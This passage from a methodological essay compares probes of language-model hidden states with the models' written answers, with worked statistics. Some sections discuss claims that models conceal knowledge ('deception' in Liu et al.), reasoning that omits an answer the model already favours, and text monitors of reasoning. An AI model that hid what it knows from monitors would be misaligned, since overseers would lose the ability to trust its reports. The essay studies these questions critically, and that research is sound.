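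Their probes predict dependency parses, which are trees linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", one link joins "prints" to "aggravate". The structural probe learns a projection of the hidden states in which the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them. The orthogonal probe is a variant that rotates and rescales the hidden states, and the head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on. All three were trained on about 40,000 automatically parsed newspaper sentences. The score is the share of links the probe gets right.

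For behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test suites with 1,000 minimal pairs each. A minimal pair consists of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differs from it slightly, such as the same sentence with "aggravates". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They then checked how well the probe's score on the acceptable sentences predicted a model's BLiMP accuracy:

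| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that we should expect a model whose probe finds 10 percentage points more of the links to have 1.3 points higher BLiMP accuracy. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation between models that the probe explains, with a small penalty that can push it below zero. None of the relationships is statistically significant.

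BLiMP's suites cover 13 grammatical phenomena. The syntax probes had a significant result on only one, anaphor agreement (such as choosing between "himself" and "herself"), where two of the three probes had adjusted R² values of 0.27 and 0.36. Agarwal and colleagues are suspicious of even this result because a control probe trained to recover differences in word meaning, not syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, with an adjusted R² of 0.30.

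They also checked, in four hard suites, whether the structural probe found the one link that should matter most in each sentence, such as the link from "prints" to "aggravate". In three of the suites, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Two unrelated tests that each succeed half the time would match 50% of the time, and two that succeed 80% and 40% of the time would match 44% of the time. The observed rates are therefore in the range we would expect if finding the link had nothing to do with choosing the right verb. Only eight of the 67 suites had at least five models whose probes scored significantly better on sentences from pairs the model got right.

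The paper's conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" performance on these evaluations is too strong. The structural probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 with BLiMP accuracy. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The models also come from fewer than 32 families, so the true uncertainty is larger. The results are good evidence against a strong relationship, and against using a syntax probe's score as a substitute for testing behaviour.

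The two tests measure different abilities, so these results don't show that models fail to use the syntax they encode. The probe has to recover every syntactic link in an acceptable sentence and is never given the unacceptable one. The model has to prefer one sentence over another, and a single cue may be enough for that. It might choose "aggravate" because a plural noun came earlier, without representing the rest of the tree. A matched test would train a probe to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, evaluate it on phenomena that were not in its training data, and compare its choices with the model's on the same pairs.

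### When the model's output is the target

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, chose a target that needs no human labels. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to explain its reasoning before answering, and trained a linear probe to predict the answer it would give. The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, from layer 18 of 32, before the model had written anything.

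Ashok and May used validation data to find the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions matched the model's eventual answers. When the probe's confidence was above this threshold, the system returned its prediction and stopped; otherwise, the model reasoned as usual. Over 27 classification datasets, this reduced the computation needed for generation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points.

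Average accuracy rose by about half a point, even though the probe learned only to imitate the model, not to predict the truth. Where the probe mispredicted the model's answer, the model was also more likely to be wrong, so some of the probe's mispredictions were correct answers. A score for predicting outputs and a score for predicting the truth can therefore move in opposite directions on the same item.

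The same method can predict behaviour that has no true or false answer. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made confident predictions about refusal for 83% of the requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. On two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones, it made confident predictions for 15% and 44% of the questions. These results don't show that the model had already decided, since the wording of a request may be enough to predict a refusal.

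When Ashok and May changed the target to whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong, the probe did little better than chance. They suggest that a probe would need knowledge the model lacks to detect its errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because Orgad and colleagues predicted errors on trivia questions from the end of the prompt, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.77. Their models answered without being asked to reason first, so less could change between the point where the probe was applied and the answer.

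### When the target is the model's own mistake

Orgad and colleagues studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets. Each model answered freely, and a linear probe then predicted whether the answer was correct. The probe worked best when applied to the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than to the end of the reply.

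The paper's main comparison, on three datasets, covers only the instruction-tuned models, and the probe beats every output score. The full results are more varied. These are the AUCs on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on WinoBias, where the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to:

| Model | TriviaQA: best output score | TriviaQA: probe | WinoBias: best output score | WinoBias: probe |
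|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

On trivia, the base models' token probabilities are as good as the probe. The probe does better only after instruction tuning, mostly because the output scores get worse.

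A probe that detects an error may have no information about the right answer. If it flags "Melbourne" as wrong, Canberra, Sydney and every other city remain possible. How much an error detector narrows down the answer depends on the number of options. WinoBias offers two, so ruling out the wrong one identifies the right one. With four options, a perfect error detector still leaves three, and with an open question it leaves too many to list. The probe may also be responding to the question more than the answer, since the probes at the end of the prompt did fairly well before there was any answer to check.

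Orgad and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment to test whether the probe could be used to find the right answer. They sampled 30 replies to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this improved accuracy on all three datasets they tried. The gains were tiny on trivia questions that the model usually answered correctly, but reached 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions that it usually got wrong or answered inconsistently.

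This is better evidence that the hidden states help to identify correct answers, but the large gains come partly from how the researchers formed the groups. One group contains questions for which the same wrong answer made up at least half of the 30 samples and the right answer appeared at least once. Choosing the most common answer must fail on nearly every question in that group, so the probe had almost nothing to lose there and a lot to gain. The fair figure is the gain over all questions, which also counts the cases where the probe replaces a right answer with a wrong one. (The paper also reports a large gain for a group in which, by its own definition, the right answer never appears. It probably means the neighbouring group, in which the right answer appears at least once.)

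The correctness probes also transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually did no better than the output scores on another, unless the two tasks required similar skills. So "correctness of the model's own answer" may be a different target on different tasks.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

A probe gives a score for every item, but a model may refuse, ramble or answer in the wrong format. The researcher then has to decide how to score those replies, and that decision can determine whether the probe or the model's generations score higher.

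In an invented example, a probe and a model each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The probe gets 750 right. The model gives 900 readable answers, of which 720 are right, and 100 replies that contain neither YES nor NO. On those 100 questions, the probe gets 60 right, and a forced choice between the model's two answer tokens would get 70 right.

| Treatment of the 100 unreadable replies | Probe | Output | Gap |
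|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 75.0% | 72.0% | +3.0 points |
| Drop those questions from both sides | 76.7% | 80.0% | −3.3 points |
| Drop them from the output side only | 75.0% | 80.0% | −5.0 points |
| Use forced choice for them | 75.0% | 79.0% | −4.0 points |

Dropping 10% of the outputs makes the probe score lower than the model's outputs instead of higher. The third row is always a mistake because its two percentages are computed on different sets of questions. The other rows support different claims about the model. Counting unreadable replies as wrong is right for a claim about how useful the model's text is. A claim about what the model encodes needs forced choice, preferably on all 1,000 questions so that every answer is collected the same way. Dropping the questions with unreadable replies from both the probe's score and the model's is defensible if the report gives the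 number dropped and limits the claim to the remaining questions.

Villuri and colleagues' results show that this happens in practice. If Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy of 84.8% counts its 113 unreadable replies as wrong, dropping them would raise it to about 93.6%, close to the 94.3% from forced choice. Nearly all of the apparent difference in accuracy would then come from the response format.

How to treat refusals depends on the target. When the target is what the model will do, a refusal is a valid outcome, and Ashok and May train probes to predict it. When the target is whether the model's answer is correct, a refusal contains no answer to grade. Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals because they are easy to classify as incorrect, and a probe could have raised its score just by detecting them. They also kept only questions for which they could extract an exact answer. Both choices make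 the test of the probe harder and fairer, but the AUCs apply only to questions the model tried to answer.

### Discarded cases and automatic graders

Researchers sometimes discard cases based on their scores. To test whether a probe could predict a model's confidence, Ashok and May ranked replies by perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words. They labelled the top and bottom quarters and discarded the middle half. This separates the two groups but removes the hardest cases. If a probe were right on 90% of the extreme cases and 60% of the middle ones, its accuracy would be 90% with the middle half discarded and 75% with all cases included.

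Discarding outliers can favour the model instead. If the model estimates a town's population at 40 billion and the researcher deletes that reply as a glitch, one of the model's worst errors is gone while the probe's errors remain. Any exclusion rule should drop the item for both the model and the probe, and the researcher should fix the rule before seeing which one it helps.

Free text also needs a grader, and graders make mistakes. Orgad and colleagues mostly used a rule that counted a reply as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. Manual checks showed that the rule worked in almost all cases, but it rejected correct answers on one dataset, so they used a language model to grade that one.

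Grading errors often affect only one of the two measurements. Suppose a probe classifies statements built from reference answers, which need no grading, while a string match grades the model's written answers. If the model is right 80% of the time and the string match rejects one correct answer in 20, the model's measured accuracy is 76%, and a probe with 80% accuracy appears 4 points more accurate. When the target is the correctness of the model's own answer, the grader's mistakes also enter the probe's training labels, and the probe may learn to predict the grader's verdicts. Marking a random sample of a few hundred answers by hand, without knowing those verdicts, gives an estimate of how often the grader rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. If these errors could produce a gap as large as the one observed between probe and generation, the grader needs fixing before the gap is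 interpreted.

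## Giving the probe and the prompt equal help

Even when the model, prompt and target match, the probe usually gets more help. The researcher trains it on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, tries it at many layers and fits its cut-off, but asks the model only one question in one wording. Each of these advantages can raise the probe's score even if the model contains no more information about the target.

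### How help raises a score

Labelled examples show what the researcher means by the labels. Suppose labellers count sarcasm as harassment, and 15 of 100 test passages are sarcastic but otherwise harmless. A model that understands every passage but defines harassment more narrowly would score 85%, while a probe could learn the labellers' convention and score 100%. Labels also show how common each answer is, so a probe can gain accuracy just by favouring the more common answer.

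The fitted cut-off corrects a bias towards one answer, such as that of Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to every question. Researchers can also test the probe at many layers, and they often report only the best result.

### Probes against GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared linear probes with the answers of two early language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The accuracies were:

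| Dataset | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe did better every time, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. (About 62% of BoolQ's questions have yes as the answer, so neither method clearly beats answering yes to everything there.)

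But the probes had learned from each dataset's training examples, while the models answered without any. For context, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs, which changed its weights. The fine-tuned model's answers were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. These differences imply that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 76.1% to about 85.7% on SciQ, and from 51.1% to about 67.5% on CREAK.

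This badly weakens the claim that GPT-2 XL concealed what it knew. The claim depended on the probe outperforming the model's output, but on the two datasets where the probe's lead was largest, the lead disappeared once the output had labels too.

Liu and colleagues also checked how confident each method was when the two disagreed. They defined three kinds of disagreement:

- **Confabulation:** the model's answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
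- **"Deception":** both are confident, and only the probe is right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier papers and did not claim that the models intended anything.
- **Heterogeneity:** each method does better on a different part of the data.

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there.

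The probes were well calibrated, while the models' answers were reasonably well calibrated only on SciQ. A method is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to calibration, but calibration can improve without any gain in accuracy. Moving every probability closer to 50% can make an overconfident model better calibrated, but it doesn't change accuracy because no answer crosses the cut-off.

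A badly placed cut-off could explain the results on CREAK. Both models scored close to 50%, as they would if they gave the same answer to nearly every claim. If a model confidently answered "true" every time, each false claim that the probe confidently rejected would count as "deception". Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment, and they thought better prompts would probably change the pattern, especially on CREAK. Fitting the cut-off would have been another easy check.

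They combined the methods by taking a weighted average of the two probabilities, with the weight chosen on 500 validation questions. The combination beat the probe alone in four of the six cases. On SciQ, the gains were 0.9 and 1.9 points, compared with the probe's leads of 2.7 and 4.5 points over the model's answers, although the paper describes the gains as nearly as large as those leads. Some of the gain may come from a difference in prompts, since the probe was applied to each question with a proposed answer attached, while the model answered from the question alone.

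### Results from a newer model

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran a similar comparison on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence, positive film reviews and GPT-4o's own errors on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for it. They scored both the probes and the model's yes-or-no logit margin by AUC, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the results. With enough labels, the probes could beat the logit margin, and they were far ahead on SimpleQA.

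Tillman and Mossing also put 1 to 32 labelled examples in the prompt. This didn't help, and on harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the answers worse. The passages were often hundreds of tokens long, so the prompts may have become too long for the model to use well.

These results are better evidence of a gap than the ones from GPT-2 XL, but the prompted model still had less help than the probe. Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune GPT-4o, put little effort into the prompt and did not let the model reason first, and they say their estimates of its performance are probably too low. They also kept only the SimpleQA questions for which GPT-4o's five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so a probe could do well just by recognising the kinds of question that GPT-4o gets wrong.

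The most efficient use of labels was to ask GPT-4o the yes-or-no question and then probe the last token of that prompt. Combining this probe with the logit margin was barely better than using the better of the two alone. McKenzie and colleagues combined probes on Llama-3.3-70B with monitors that mostly used other models, and the combination often did better than either alone. A gain from combining two methods may therefore come from differences in model or prompt, and doesn't by itself show that the model has knowledge missing from its output.

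### Counterparts for the output

Each kind of help for the probe has a counterpart for the output:

| Help for the probe | Counterpart for the output |
|---|---|
| Labelled training examples | The same examples in the prompt, or light fine-tuning on them |
| A fitted cut-off | A cut-off on the logit margin, fitted to the same examples |
| A choice of layer, token pooling and regularisation | A choice among several prompts on the same development set |

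Adding the counterparts one at a time shows how much of a gap each explains. In an invented example, a probe trained on 500 labelled items scores 80% on new ones:

| Help for the output | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 18 points |
| Best of ten prompts | 68% | 12 points |
| The same, with a fitted cut-off | 73% | 7 points |
| The same, with 16 worked examples | 75% | 5 points |
| Fine-tuning on all 500 items | 79% | 1 point |

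The 18-point gap shows how much one untuned prompt misses. Ordinary help for the output removes nearly all of the gap, so it would be wrong to call it knowledge that the model can't express.

Labels can produce real gains this large. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), language models classified German survey answers about why people had taken part. Worked examples raised macro F1 by 0.18 in two open models, and fine-tuning raised a GPT model's score by another 0.16, to 0.87. But the benefit depends on the task. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), a classifier fine-tuned on ten examples per category did more than 5% better than GPT-4 without examples on two tasks, but no better on sentiment.

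Worked examples use only a few of the labels, since 500 long passages may not fit in a prompt, while fine-tuning can use them all. Worked examples given to both the probe and the prompted model can help the probe too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generally made truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B more accurate. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, examples that included false answers helped about as much as correct ones, so the benefit probably came from the added context and format.

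### Does fine-tuning teach the model something new?

The main objection to using fine-tuning as the probe's counterpart is that it can change millions of weights, so the model may answer correctly because it has learned something new. It can also change the hidden states that the researcher probed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that after such fine-tuning, probes for honest and dishonest conditions gained 0.162 to 0.275 in AUC across five models.

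But training a probe also adds information. The logit margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so fine-tuning only the output weights for YES and NO would turn it into a linear probe on the last layer, apart from the constant b. Such a probe is a very light form of fine-tuning, and the two methods differ mainly in how many weights are trained on the labels.

An experiment by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, shows how much a probe can add. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its hidden states for one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The model got no examples, while the probe trained on 288 labelled trials in each round of cross-validation:

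| Stage of training | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 11.1% (chance) | 98.3% |
| Finished base model | 89.6% | 99.1% |

When the network's weights were still random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. The added vector left a trace in the later hidden states, and the probe learned from the labels to detect it. Its accuracy could not reflect concealed knowledge, because the network had not learned anything yet.

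(The 89.6% also depends on where the researchers added the vector. They chose the layer and strength that gave the finished model its best score. Adding the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0 reduced its accuracy to 37.7%.)

Testing a model on topics absent from its fine-tuning data can show whether its gains come from new facts. Labels on statements about inventions can't teach a model the capital of Peru, so if fine-tuning on them improves answers about cities, it has most likely taught the model how to answer the questions. This argument is weaker for logic puzzles, because both a model and an expressive probe could learn a method from solved examples and apply it to new ones. Varying the amount of fine-tuning data also helps, since a large gain from a few dozen examples is more likely to come from learning the format than from new knowledge.

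If the probe still does better than the model's output after fine-tuning, the case for a real gap is much stronger. If the output now matches the probe, we may not know whether fine-tuning drew out knowledge the model already had or taught it new skills, but the probe's original lead is no longer good evidence that the model was concealing what it knew.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

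Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the probe's score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the true accuracy. Suppose a probe has a true accuracy of 70% at each of 32 layers and is tested on 200 items, so each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would be about 77% on average. The inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

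Choosing a probe's layer on the test data inflates its score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task, when researchers chose among 12 layers. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, the inflation averaged 0.034 over 36 comparisons and reached 0.191 in one. In nine of the comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output layer only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

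Nested cross-validation avoids this problem:

1. Divide the items into five parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, cross-validate a probe at every layer and choose the best layer.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all four parts, and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, then average the five scores.

It is fine for the best layer to differ between rounds, because the final score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Other choices, such as regularisation and pooling, also belong in step 2. The prompt for the model's output should be chosen using the same four parts.

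With plenty of data, a separate test set works just as well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice could not bias the test results.

When a dataset is small, researchers also need to check how well the probe scores on shuffled labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 100 examples and hidden states with 8,192 entries. It chose the regularisation by nested cross-validation, then repeated the procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels to measure the scores expected by chance. A researcher who reports only the best layer's score has to compare it with the best layer's score from each shuffled run.

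### When a text-only baseline matches the probe

A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's score someone could get from the words alone. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones, and fits a logistic regression to the results. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares several baselines with a probe that distinguishes ten emotions:

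| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on the token vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe is 53.6 points above chance but only 9.0 above the word-count baseline. The smaller figure is the better estimate of what the model's computation adds. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both the most common label and a text classifier. That study uses the probe's peak score, so this rule works only if the researchers choose the peak layer without looking at the test data.

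The baseline should have the same labels and test items as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a baseline with fewer labels than the probe would have made the probe look better. Several text features are also worth trying. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares single words, word pairs, short character sequences and prompt length, and uses the character sequences, which did best, as the baseline.

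If a text-only baseline matches the probe's score, that score is no evidence that the model computed the label. The model may still have computed it, but this test set can't show that, because the words alone predict the label. A better test set would make word counts uninformative, as the flipped negations do in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues. Word counts can also mislead in sentiment classification, where "not bad" is praise. On that task, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUC of 0.97 for a method that uses activations and 0.83 for TF-IDF.

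A stronger baseline can make the comparison much closer. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes to predict whether a model's written reasoning would lead to the correct answer to a maths problem. Their text-only baseline was BERT, a small language model from 2018. These are the accuracies before the models had written anything, with chance at 50%:

| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B: BERT | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Mistral-7B: BERT | Mistral-7B: probe |
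|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe did better than BERT in all six cases, but by 3 points or less in three of them. Afzal and colleagues tested every layer and appear to have chosen the best by its test accuracy, but they tested BERT only once. With 1,000 test items, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the choice of layer could account for the small leads. The 7.3-point lead on Olympiad problems is harder to explain that way.

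### Written reasoning as extra computation

A model that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its answer runs 300 more forward passes than one that answers immediately. A probe at the end of the prompt can't use any of this computation. Afzal and colleagues selected problems so that Llama-3.1-8B solved half of them with reasoning. Without reasoning, it solved only 9% of the selected AQuA problems and 18% of the Olympiad ones.

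A comparison with reasoning on only one side could therefore mistake the benefit of reasoning for a difference between probes and generations.

Hidden states from a model's written reasoning can carry the answer into a run without that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single states from written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% did in Qwen 2.5 7B.

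On some tasks, though, a probe can predict the final answer before any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* gives results for five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks. Averaged over the models, they are:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
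| Judging social behaviour | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The researchers suggest that models work out the logic answers during the reasoning, which would explain the low AUC. The averages fit this only partly, since reasoning helped almost as much on sport, where the probe did well. The results for individual models fit it worse. On logic, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 points, yet its probe had the highest AUC of the five, at 0.878. Reasoning didn't help Gemma 2 2B, whose probe had the lowest AUC, at 0.688. Some answers may be hard to predict simply because the model is unsure and sampling makes them vary.

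Other studies place probes at successive points in the reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model's next proposed answer would be correct. For a Llama-based model on maths problems, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to that answer, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. Afzal and colleagues found that extra reasoning sometimes did not improve the probe's accuracy. For Llama on Olympiad problems, it was 76.4% at the start of the reasoning and 75.9% at the end.

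The text becomes more informative as the reasoning continues. When Mistral worked on AQuA problems, BERT overtook the probe between 60% and 90% of the way through the reasoning. When Mistral was about to fail, it often wrote that the answer options must be wrong, and BERT could learn to recognise such remarks. A text-only baseline therefore needs access to the same part of the reasoning as the probe.

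A probe can also predict from position alone whether a model has committed to an answer, because models usually commit late. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a probe that reads the end of each sentence and predicts whether the model has made no guess, an intermediate guess or its final one. The probe uses only a window of recent sentences to limit the effect of position.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave the output a fair chance at every point. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and tried to predict each model's final multiple-choice answer in three ways:

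- **Probe:** a classifier that combines hidden states from all the reasoning so far. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.
- **Forced answer:** they stopped the reasoning, asked the same model for its answer at once, and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D.
- **Text monitor:** Gemini-2.5-Flash read the reasoning so far and reported which answer the model had settled on, if any.

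On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, although the pattern was less clear for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues call the early reasoning on MMLU performative because the model keeps reasoning without revealing an answer it already favours. The comparison supports the narrower finding that the written reasoning omits this answer. It doesn't show that the model can't or won't give the answer, since forcing the model to answer produced it without labels or a probe. The monitor also had a different task, because it could reply that the model had not yet settled on an answer.

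The probe did outperform the forced answer in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by a margin that grew as the reasoning went on. The researchers suggest that the sudden request for an answer may be unlike anything those models would normally write. They also report results from the probe's best layer. The GPQA test set has only 157 questions, so small differences on it mean little. A stronger test would choose the layer using other questions, try several wordings of the request, and compare the probe with the best forced answer at each point in the reasoning.

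## Finding where an answer is lost between hidden state and text

If a probe still beats the model's written answers in a matched comparison, something goes wrong between the hidden state and the text. Reading the answer at each step can show where. Villuri and colleagues did this with their logic test, and this section covers their results in full because they lead to an unusually specific diagnosis.

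### The false conclusions

The test has 600 logical arguments, each with one valid and one invalid conclusion. A language model wrote the invalid conclusions under strict rules. In 527 cases it flipped a negation, in 46 it swapped in a different person or thing, and in 27 it exchanged parts of a two-part conclusion. In an exchange, for example, the premises might show that an application builds and a module passed its tests, while the invalid conclusion is that the module builds and the application passed its tests. The valid and invalid conclusions then usually contain exactly the same words.

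A language model might leave traces of its own style in the invalid conclusions, so the researchers generated 503 more with fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all of these too.

### From 50% to 81% with one number

The readings for Qwen3-0.6B were:

| Reading | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| Logit margin, cut-off at 0 | 0.887 | 50.0% |
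| Logit margin, fitted cut-off | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| Probe | 0.964 | 89.8% |

The probe is 39.8 points more accurate than the written answers. Moving the cut-off on the logit margin recovers 31.0 of those points without using any hidden states, so the hidden states account for at most the remaining 8.8.

The reason is the threshold offset, which we can calculate as

offset = average margin / standard deviation of the margins

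For Qwen3-0.6B, this is 4.6. The fitted cut-off was 2.93, and if that is close to the average margin, one standard deviation is about 0.64. Valid conclusions would then have an average margin of about 3.3 and invalid ones about 2.5. The margin for YES is smaller when the conclusion is invalid, but a margin of 2.5 still makes YES 12 times as probable as NO.

We can also check whether 81.0% is the most that a new cut-off could achieve. If the margins of the valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves of equal width, then

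best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.887 gives 80%, and an AUC of 0.964 gives 90%. Both are close to the measured accuracies, so the new cut-off gets nearly everything it can out of the margin. The other 8.8 points come from the probe's better ranking.

Villuri and colleagues fitted the cut-off on 29 logical structures and tested it on the thirtieth. The cut-off varied by only about 0.02 between rounds. Cutting at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels for individual items, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. If 90% were valid, a median cut would still reject half of all conclusions, so at least 40% of the answers would be wrong.

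A third method, developed earlier for other tasks, estimates the offset by replacing the prompt's content with a placeholder. Here it reached only 55.9% accuracy, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The cut-off also has to suit the prompt's wording. A cut-off taken from another phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy when the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% when their offsets differed by about two standard deviations.

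### What four worked examples change

Putting four solved problems in the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting the cut-off. The researchers took the examples from two structures and tested the model on the other 28:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| Margins above 0 | 100% | 52.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

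Applied to the two AUCs, the formula above gives achievable accuracies of about 80% without examples and 81% with them. The examples therefore helped mainly by moving the margins to either side of zero. Better ranking added only about a point, because the model already separated valid from invalid conclusions nearly as well without them.

The examples also changed the order of the items, though the new order was not much better. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.79, whereas shifting every margin by the same amount would have given a correlation of 1.

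Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve. Reasoning probably helps the model work out the answer, as well as changing how readily it outputs YES.

The offset can appear in a model that was never trained to please people, who tend to like agreement. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B had no such training, and it also answered YES to almost everything, with an offset of 2.6 and a margin AUC of 0.91. The base version of Qwen3-4B had almost no offset. These figures come from a different prompt format, so we can't tell whether later training made the small model's offset larger.

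### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new cut-off |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Nothing decodable | Low | Equally low | Neither |

A high margin AUC alongside inaccurate text answers indicates a wrong threshold. If the margin AUC is near 0.5, the probe AUC shows whether the hidden state contains information about the answer that the margin does not reflect.

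A toy model with two numbers in its final hidden state illustrates a misaligned readout. The first number tracks how formal the text is, and the second tracks whether the conclusion is valid. If the output weights for YES minus NO are (1, 0), the margin equals the first number and contains no information about validity, whatever cut-off is used. A probe can still score well by putting its weight on the second number.

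Real models can have both problems at once. Qwen3-0.6B has a badly wrong threshold and a slightly misaligned readout. Its valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction that produces the margin, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction, so the readout achieved about 75% of the available separation. In Qwen3-4B, which has neither problem, both distances were 3.74.

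### The larger models

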